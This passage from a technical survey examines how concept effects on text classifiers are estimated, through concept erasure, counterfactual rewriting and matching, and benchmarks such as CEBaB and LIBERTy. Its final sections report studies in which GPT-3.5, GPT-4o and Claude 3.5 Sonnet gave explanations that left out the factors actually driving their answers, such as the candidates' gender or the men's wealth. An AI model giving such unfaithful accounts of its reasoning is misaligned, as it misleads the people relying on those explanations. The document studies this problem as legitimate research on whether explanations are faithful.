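| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimate is within 0.04 of the true effect in every row, but this can be a large relative error when the effect is small. For example, when race and mood are almost uncorrelated, the estimate is more than three times the true effect.

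The comparison with ConExp is less fair than it looks, because the "true effect" and TReATE both add up absolute changes text by text, while ConExp takes the difference between two averages. Deleting the adjectives probably makes positive reviews seem less positive and negative reviews less negative. These changes would largely cancel in CaCE as Goyal and colleagues define it, so the CaCE of adjectives could be close to the ConExp of 0.010. Feder and colleagues' formal definition of TReATE also averages before taking absolute values, but their estimator takes absolute values before averaging.

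### Linear erasure

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes a concept without retraining BERT. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation, then deletes the direction that this classifier uses. If w is the classifier's list of weights, each representation a becomes:

```
a − (w · a / w · w) w
```

Another linear classifier may still be able to predict the concept from what is left, so the procedure repeats until none can. A later method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), replaces the repetition with a single formula. It changes the representations as little as possible while making their average the same for texts with and without the concept, which is enough to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the concept.

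In the table, INLP greatly overestimates the effects of gender and race. Feder and colleagues suggest that this may be because INLP has no control concepts to preserve. An invented example shows how that could happen. A representation consists of two numbers, F for good food and S for good service. Each is 1 in half of the reviews and 0 in the rest, and they agree in 90% of them. The classifier outputs F and ignores S, so service has no effect. Setting S to the same value everywhere is not enough to erase service, because F still predicts it with 90% accuracy. LEACE would therefore also change F:

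```
F becomes F − 0.8 × (S − 0.5)
S becomes 0.5
```

The first number now averages 0.5 with or without good service. But the classifier's output has changed by 0.4 for every review, even though the classifier never used service.

No method can fully avoid this conflict, because a representation that perfectly preserves the opinion of the food will always contain some information about the service if the two are correlated. CausaLM's control task limits how much information about the food is lost, and λ sets the balance between preserving that information and removing information about the service. In the experiments, classifiers trained on the altered representation could predict gender only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy on the control concepts was 2 to 10 percentage points lower than before. These checks are useful because they do not require counterfactual texts. However,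 Feder and colleagues warn that they show only that a classifier could not find the information, which may still be there in some other form.

### What removal measures

Erasing a concept from a representation can have a different effect from changing it in the text. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a probability of 0.7 for "joy" if it is about a woman and 0.5 if it is about a man. Changing the gender in the text changes the probability by 0.2. If the gender were erased from the representation instead, the classifier might give both sentences 0.6, a change of only 0.1 for each.

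By this reasoning, CausaLM's estimates for gender should be about half of the true effects, which are measured by swapping women and men. But all of them are larger than that. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only switch a concept off, not change female to male, but they take the results as evidence that it works anyway. The estimates could also be close to the true effects partly by coincidence, if some other source of change makes up for the missing half.

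Retraining is one such source. CaCE describes a fixed classifier, but TReATE compares two classifiers trained separately. Even on identical data, two training runs usually produce slightly different probabilities, and these differences can't cancel out because TReATE adds up their absolute values. This would fit the results for gender and race, where CausaLM overestimates five of the six effects and has its largest relative error on the smallest one. Feder and colleagues describe a suitable control, in which BERT's training continues on the same texts without the extra tasks and they measure how much the predictions change. Their tables of estimated and true effects do not include this control.

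The second classifier can also learn to compensate for the missing gender information by relying more on other clues, such as the place a sentence mentions. The difference in output then measures how the predictions would change if the classifier had been built without information about gender, which is useful for deciding whether to withhold that information. In the versions with the strongest correlation, removing gender raised accuracy on balanced test data from 92.4% to 97.1%. But the difference in output does not measure how the existing classifier responds to a woman's name.

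For adjectives, removing the concept comes closer to answering the right question, because the counterfactual reviews also have no adjectives. In general, removal makes sense only if a text can lack the concept. A review can leave out any mention of the service, but an English sentence about a particular person usually reveals their gender through a name or pronoun.

Removal needs no text generator, which was a strong advantage in 2021 and is still some advantage for concepts that are hard to rewrite. Feder and colleagues mention a doctor's verbose style in clinical notes, where replacing the long words could also change the medical content. They also applied CausaLM to topics, for which they had no counterfactual texts. A topic typical of film reviews had an estimated effect of 0.207 on the classification of film reviews and 0.140 on that of electronics reviews. It is plausible that the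 effect is larger for film reviews, but they had no true effects to check the sizes against. Now that language models can write fluent counterfactuals, rewriting is usually the better choice for estimating CaCE. It leaves the classifier unchanged, can move a concept between any two values and requires only the classifier's outputs. Anyone can also read the rewritten texts to see what has changed, which is impossible with an altered list of numbers.

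### Internal directions and their effects

INLP and LEACE look for directions that reveal a concept, but such directions may have little influence on the output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) examine what determines this influence in language models. Their concepts are properties of the text the model is about to write. They measure how strongly the model expresses a concept by adding up the probabilities of certain words, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

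For a small step along a direction v, the change in this total is approximately:

```
σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)
```

Jv is the change in the raw score of every word in the vocabulary, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity (how much the step changes the output), responsiveness (how easily the concept's probability can change in this context) and alignment (whether the step favours the concept's words over others).

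The effect of a step depends on context, as an invented two-word vocabulary shows. A step raises the raw score of "cannot" by 1 and lowers that of "can" by 1. If both words have a probability of 0.5, the formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per unit of step. If "cannot" has a probability of only 0.01, the formula gives about 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02, so the same change in raw scores has about 1/25 of the effect.

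In experiments with four language models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, a step along a concept's direction could make the concept less likely. Directions from linear classifiers had less capacity than directions from the difference of averages. When Shafran and Geva restricted the classifiers to directions with high capacity, the classifiers became 17% to 118% better at steering the models' output, while their accuracy in detecting concepts fell by only 3%. The effect of a direction therefore depends on the text being processed, and its effect in one context is weak evidence of its effect in others.

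Rountree and colleagues take a different approach and train a network so that its concept representations have the desired effects. They have tested it on aircraft control, driving and bird photographs, but not on text. Their system, CCW-Net, keeps an existing network fixed and adds a new part that represents each concept by a separate vector. A final component computes the output from these vectors alone. The method borrows from mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the intermediate steps that carry it, and adds three requirements to the training:

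- Necessity: replacing the vector of an absent concept with one that represents its presence should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: the contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- Independence: the total change in the output should equal the sum of the concepts' separate contributions.

Rountree and colleagues state that the resulting effects apply only inside the added part, from concept vectors to output. These effects do not show how the original network responds to a concept, or what would happen if someone changed the input. The necessity requirement also makes them hard to compare with CaCE. An analyst would calculate the CaCE of "crest" for a bird classifier by adding a crest to every bird without one and measuring the change in the output. CCW-Net is trained to make the corresponding change inside the network as close to zero as possible.

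## Using concept effects to judge explanations

An explanation method outputs a score for how much a concept matters to a classifier. A reader can see whether the score is plausible, but not whether it is right. Counterfactual pairs make it possible to check:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in one concept.
2. Run the classifier on both texts in each pair and subtract the outputs. This is the measured effect.
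3. Give the explanation method the first text and the intended change, but not the second text, and record its estimate.
4. Calculate how far the estimate is from the measured effect, and average over all the pairs.

A correct explanation describes what the classifier does, even if the classifier is wrong. In the restaurant reviews collected by Abraham and colleagues, removing a complaint about the food raised human ratings by 1.37 stars but BERT's predictions by only 1.00. An explanation of BERT that gave the effect as 1.37 stars would match the human ratings but overstate the effect on BERT by more than a third.

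### Reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB dataset from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the website OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited these reviews, expanding the set to 15,089 texts. Each edit had a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing any mention of the noise. Five workers then judged the opinions in each text, and for 99% of the edits, the majority judgment matched the editor's goal.

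The training set for the classifiers under study contained only one version of each review. If it had contained several, a classifier could have learned the effects by comparing versions, which a classifier trained on ordinary reviews cannot do.

The score for an explanation method is its average error:

```
error = average over pairs of  distance( f(x′) − f(x), estimate )
```

The effect and the estimate are both lists with one number per class, and Abraham and colleagues measure the distance between them in three ways. Cosine distance compares only their directions. L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which depends on both direction and size. The norm difference compares only their sizes. In an invented example, an edit changes the probabilities of a "bad", "average" and "good" rating by −0.3, 0 and +0.3:

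| Estimate | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, 0, +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1, 0, +0.1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| −0.3, +0.3, 0 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 |
| +0.3, 0, −0.3 | 2 | 0.85 | 0 |

An explanation method can do well on one distance and badly on another. For example, the last estimate has a norm difference of zero even though it points in exactly the wrong direction, and the second has a cosine distance of zero even though it is only a third of the correct size.

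Abraham and colleagues tested ConExp, TCAV, INLP, CausaLM, ConceptSHAP and S-Learner. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a prediction among concepts, and S-Learner trains a simple model to predict the classifier's output from the concept labels. They also tested a baseline that uses a random real review with the desired opinions of all four aspects as the counterfactual. The baseline did best overall, though INLP tied with it on cosine distance. S-Learner was the only other method to match the best result on any distance.

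Abraham and colleagues conclude that the field needs better explanation methods. Their comparison favours the baseline and S-Learner, which received the direction of the change and a prediction of every opinion in the review. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM received neither. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, so they give the same estimate whether the opinion of the service becomes positive or negative. TCAV measures sensitivity to a tiny step. This sensitivity is on a different scale from a change in probability, so TCAV's L2 distance would be large even if it ranked the concepts perfectly.

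Although the baseline is simple, it controls for the other three aspects, as backdoor adjustment does, by choosing a review with the same opinions of them. Its success is evidence that controlling for confounders matters more than access to the network's internals.

Gat and colleagues later tested rewriting and matching on the same reviews. The table gives the mean of the three distances, averaged over five classifiers and 24 concept changes. The first column of results uses one counterfactual or match per review, and the second averages over ten.

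| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with a network trained on the causal graph | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on the other opinions (the earlier baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a network trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
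| Picking any review with the new opinion | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting roughly halved the error of the earlier baseline. The last row shows a weakness of the error score. Ten random reviews gave a lower error than one review matched on the other opinions (0.54 against 0.58), although random picking controls for nothing and gives ConExp when averaged over many originals. A method can therefore lower its error by reducing random variation without reducing confounding. Anyone interested in CaCE would rather reduce the confounding, because only random variation averages out over a population.

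### Texts generated from a causal model

A human edit only approximates the counterfactual. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by generating both texts in a pair from their own equations. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, has three datasets, in which a classifier predicts workplace violence from an interview with a nurse, a disease from a patient's post on a medical forum, or the quality of a job applicant from a personal statement. The texts average 311 to 351 words, and each test set contains 932 to 1,317 pairs.

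Toker and colleagues turn off GPT-4o's random choice of words to keep the noise the same within a pair, but the stories it generates then tend to be much alike. They restore variety by giving each pair a template, such as the outline of a real forum post, and a persona, such as a person's job, hobby and family.

Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They could find 94% of the concept values overall, but only 85% in the personal statements. If a statement never reveals the applicant's socioeconomic status, for example, changing that status may have little effect on the text.

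Toker and colleagues report the average error and also a score for order-faithfulness, which requires an explanation to rank effects correctly. For each class, they take two possible changes to the same text and check whether the one with the larger measured effect also has the larger effect in the explanation. Suppose less education changes an applicant's "outstanding" score by −0.30 and less experience changes it by −0.10. An explanation that gives −0.08 and −0.15 has the order wrong, while one that gives −0.03 and −0.01 has it right, even though both values are far too small. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5 if there were no ties.

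The table shows averages over five classifiers and three datasets. The editing model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a different model wrote the reference texts.

| Method | Average error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted values of the concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
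| Matching on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a network not trained for the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Language-model edits | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease dataset and three classifiers only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Language-model edits were far better than any kind of matching on the restaurant reviews, but they were worse than every kind on LIBERTy, where their order-faithfulness was no better than guessing. Matching with a network trained to predict the label was no better than random on the restaurant reviews but was the best method on LIBERTy.

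### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. People wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals by editing reviews, and a language model asked to edit a review does much the same thing. The researchers argue that CEBaB therefore tests how well a model imitates human editors, while LIBERTy tests whether an explanation reflects the process that generated the data. Matched texts come from that process, but a language model's edits come from its own assumptions.

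One of the earlier results supports them. The most accurate rewriter on the restaurant reviews was T5, which is much smaller than ChatGPT but had trained on human edits from the same collection. But imitating a careful editor is right if the analyst wants to change one opinion and keep the others. CEBaB's editors had those instructions, so its pairs measure something close to a direct effect, and the fact that people wrote them doesn't make them a poor reference for it.

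LIBERTy's pairs measure total effects. In the equations for job applicants, gender influences quality only through education and its consequences, so changing an applicant's gender from female to male can also change the degree from a bachelor's to a master's. Gemini's prompt mentioned that education might need to change but did not specify by how much, and Gemini could not infer this from one personal statement.

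This difference probably accounts for some of the errors, but it does not fit the results for the separate datasets:

| Dataset | Edits: error | Edits: order-faithfulness | Best matching method: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Job applicants | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Disease | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Five of the seven symptoms in the disease dataset don't affect any other symptom, so their direct and total effects are the same. If the type of effect were the main problem, edits should have done best there, but they did worst. This also counts against Toker and colleagues' explanation, because an editor doesn't need to know the equations to remove dizziness from a post when dizziness affects no other symptom.

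The prompt may explain why order-faithfulness fell to 0.10, far below the level of guessing, when the classifier was Llama 3.1. The published prompts, which are for job applicants, tell Gemini not to alter the causes of the concept being changed. In the medical posts, the disease causes every symptom, so if the same rule applied, Gemini had to remove a headache while keeping the migraine. It might then have strengthened the other signs of migraine, which would push the classifier's score in the wrong direction. Frequent ties could also lower order-faithfulness. This explanation is only a guess, but reading a few dozen edited posts would show whether it is right.

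Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the job applicants. They write that the best was the one that fixes the confounders and lets the consequences vary, and they used it in all the other experiments. But in their figures it came third, with an error of 0.57. A prompt they describe as fixing all other concepts had the lowest error, 0.54. However, the printed wording of that prompt allows changes to concepts causally linked to the edited one, so its lower error does not show that edits work better for direct effects. The 0.03 difference is also much too small to explain the reversal.

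The number of matched texts doesn't explain it either. Toker and colleagues average over three matches, which reduces random variation. But on the restaurant reviews, even averaging over ten matches lowered the error by at most 0.13, while the gap between edits and the best kind of matching on LIBERTy is 0.21 in the other direction.

The success of the best matching method is hard to explain. A network trained to predict the label places texts with the same label close together. Suppose an applicant with a master's degree has an "outstanding" score of 0.6 and would score 0.3 without the degree. Among applicants without a master's, the nearest match will probably be someone whose other strengths earn about 0.6. The estimated effect would then be close to 0 instead of −0.3.

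That would fit the poor results on the restaurant reviews. But on LIBERTy, the method was most accurate for DeBERTa, a language model trained on the same prediction task, with an error of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88. The matching network was also a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, so the two models should give similar scores to largely the same texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task produces more meaningful neighbours, but this does not explain why it did not produce them for the reviews. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

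The reversal is much smaller without the disease dataset and this one method. On the other two datasets, edits have an average error of 0.50, about the same as matching on general meaning, while matching on predicted concept values is somewhat better, at 0.44. When GPT-4o was the classifier for job applicants, edits had the lowest error of any method, 0.43. LIBERTy therefore shows that the large advantage of edits on short restaurant reviews does not carry over to other texts and total effects, but not that edits are generally a poor way to estimate effects.

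### Ranking concepts over a whole dataset

The errors above are for individual texts, but CaCE is an average. Toker and colleagues also test whether each method ranks concepts correctly over a whole dataset. To get one number for each concept, they calculate the CaCE of every change in its value, sum the absolute effects over the classes, and average over the changes.

| Method | Workplace violence | Job applicants | Disease |
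|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained to predict the label | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Matching on predicted values of the concepts | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Language-model edits | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV's concept vectors | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

On all three datasets, edits are better at ranking average effects than at ranking effects for individual texts. For workplace violence, they do nearly as well as matching on concept values, and with GPT-4o as the classifier they put 95% of concept pairs in the right order. Averaging should help in this way if many of the errors in single edits are random. On the medical posts, though, many of the errors appear to be systematic, since averaging raised the score only to about the level of guessing.

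ConceptSHAP is below 0.5 on all three datasets. It measures how much each concept contributes to the classifier's predictive performance, which may differ from the concept's causal effect. Still, someone who used its scores to rank concepts by causal effect would have been wrong more often than right.

### Are language models insensitive to race, gender and age?

The same pairs can show how strongly a classifier responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they used without training them on the task, have low sensitivity to demographic concepts. They think this probably reflects deliberate steps by the developers to reduce bias. Their sensitivity score adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 2. These are the results for workplace violence:

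| Concept | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Effect on the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.724 | 0.224 | 0.484 |
| Gender | 0.594 | 0.227 | 1.271 |
| Age | 0.300 | 0.226 | 1.154 |
| Department | 1.203 | 0.227 | 1.232 |
| Seniority | 0.413 | 0.208 | 0.560 |
| License | 0.279 | 0.211 | 0.572 |
| Years as a nurse | 0.256 | 0.211 | 0.613 |

GPT-4o has the highest score for race among the five classifiers, about 50% larger than the effect on the true label. It responds more to race and gender than to seniority, license or years of experience. Only its low score for age fits the claim, and even that score is slightly higher than its scores for license and years of experience.

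Llama 3.1 has almost the same score for all seven concepts. It is no less sensitive to race than to the nurse's department, so there is no sign that its developers singled out demographic concepts. Its scores may partly reflect changes in wording, because GPT-4o rewrites the whole interview whenever a concept changes. The score adds up absolute changes, so it includes every small response to the new wording.

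The figure of 0.724 is a total effect, so it does not show that GPT-4o discriminates by race either. In the equations, race is a number from 0 to 3, and each step adds 0.4 to the sum that determines the nurse's department. Changing a nurse's race therefore often changes their department, and GPT-4o responds very strongly to departments. It might ignore the stated race and still get a high score. Checking this would require changing the race in the interview while keeping the department, license and seniority the same.

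The results for job applicants are similarly mixed. GPT-4o's score for gender is low (0.208), but so are its scores for certificates (0.227), socioeconomic status (0.237) and volunteering (0.251). Its scores for race (0.417) and age (0.355) are higher, although race and age also affect education in the equations.

The true effects are a poor standard for judging GPT-4o. They come from equations that Toker and colleagues wrote for the benchmark. A classifier trained on data generated from those equations should learn to reproduce the effects, but GPT-4o never saw such data and can't be expected to reproduce them. For this reason, Toker and colleagues compare only the trained classifiers with the true effects.

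LIBERTy appeared in January 2026, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the three trained classifiers are small models from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since changed how they train language models, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models respond to race or gender.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and concept effects can be used to check whether the stated reasons are the real ones. In an example from *Walk the Talk*, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. It preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. When the candidates' genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, GPT-3.5 preferred the older candidate, now a woman,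 in 70 trials, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

*Walk the Talk* turns this comparison into three quantities:

```
effect          = average, over alternative values of the concept, of
                  KL( answers to edited question ‖ answers to original question )
implied effect  = share of explanations that present the concept as an influence
faithfulness    = correlation between effect and implied effect across concepts
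```

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The implied effect covers the explanations given for both the original and the edited questions. A faithful model often cites the concepts with large effects and rarely cites the others.

The effects are individual, because an explanation is about one question. They are also direct, on the grounds that an explanation should name the concepts that influenced the answer without acting through other concepts.

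GPT-4o lists the concepts in each question, proposes other values for them and writes the edited questions. Some edits change a concept's value, for example by swapping the candidates' genders, and others remove the concept. GPT-4o also reads the explanations and decides which concepts they present as influences.

The study collected 50 answers to each version of a question, which is too few for a reliable estimate on its own. Suppose a model chooses each of two answers half the time, whether or not the question is edited. One set of 50 could easily contain 28 choices of the first answer and another set 22, which gives a divergence of about 0.03 even though the edit had no effect. *Walk the Talk* reduces such errors with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all the effects together. It assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as those describing people's identity, have effects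 of similar size throughout the dataset. The effects can differ in direction, so gender might favour the first candidate in one question and the second in another.

A second hierarchical model estimates the correlations. Many questions contain only a few concepts, and a correlation based on three points is unreliable, so the model pulls each question's estimate towards the dataset average.

### What the stated reasons left out

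The study applied the method to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the faithfulness scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

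GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three, has the highest score on both sets. The intervals overlap so much that this order could be due to chance.

The results for single questions are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to choose which man is generally incompetent or answer that this cannot be determined.

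| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / implied | GPT-4o: effect / implied | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. The correlation across these three concepts is −0.5, or −0.34 with the hierarchical model.

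The other two scores are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had the second-largest effect. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three effects round to 0.03, so no concept made much difference to its answer. A correlation doesn't reflect the overall size of the effects, so Claude's score depends on differences too small to matter, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00. For a single question, the separate effects and implied effects are therefore a better guide than the faithfulness score.

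All three models nearly always answered the original question with "undetermined", and the two GPT models justified this by saying that the situation was ambiguous. But when an edit removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The situation was just as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity cannot have been the whole reason. *Walk the Talk* concludes that the explanations hide the influence of safety training, which teaches models not to make judgements about social groups. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that mentioning wealth changed the answers, not how the models came to respond that way.

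Other explanations hid a bias. When the men's wealth was swapped so that the man who asked for help was the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent. This kind of omission was more common for GPT-3.5, while hidden caution was more common for GPT-4o. So although GPT-3.5 has the higher faithfulness score, its omissions are arguably more harmful. Prompting the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so.

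One of the medical questions is about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. One would want to read the edited question before calling these explanations unfaithful, because the same sentence describes the patient as "alert and oriented" and as anorexic. If the edit removed both descriptions, it also removed the diagnosis, and a large effect would be expected.

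For GPT-4o, the patient's mental state had an effect of only 0.04, which *Walk the Talk* still counts as one of the model's largest effects on this question. In the bake sale question, the paper counts effects of 0.03 as close to zero. An explanation that leaves out a concept with an effect of 0.04 is not seriously misleading.

### Errors in the measuring instrument

These comparisons all depend on the quality of the edits. *Walk the Talk* acknowledges that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when it listed concepts, edited questions or read explanations. A failed edit makes a concept look unimportant, so an explanation that correctly cites the concept will seem unfaithful. An edit that changes too much makes a concept look more important than it is, so an explanation that wrongly cites it will seem faithful. The study also used GPT-4o to help judge its own explanations, so anything it fails to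 recognise about its reasons could affect the judgement. Using a different model to prepare the questions would be a simple way to check for this.

The scores changed little once the sample had at least 15 questions, but a sample of 30 may still not represent a whole dataset. The three models also date from 2024 or earlier. The scores are therefore better evidence that the method can detect misleading explanations than of how often current models give them.

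A harder problem arises when two concepts carry the same information. If a medical question mentions both a patient's fever and her high temperature, removing either one alone leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Both concepts then have zero effect, so a truthful explanation that cites the fever looks unfaithful. Halpern and Pearl's example of two arsonists raises the same problem, since either match alone is enough to burn down the forest. *Walk the Talk* suggests changing several concepts at once. Removing both the fever and the temperature would show that the model relies on them, but not how to divide the credit between them.
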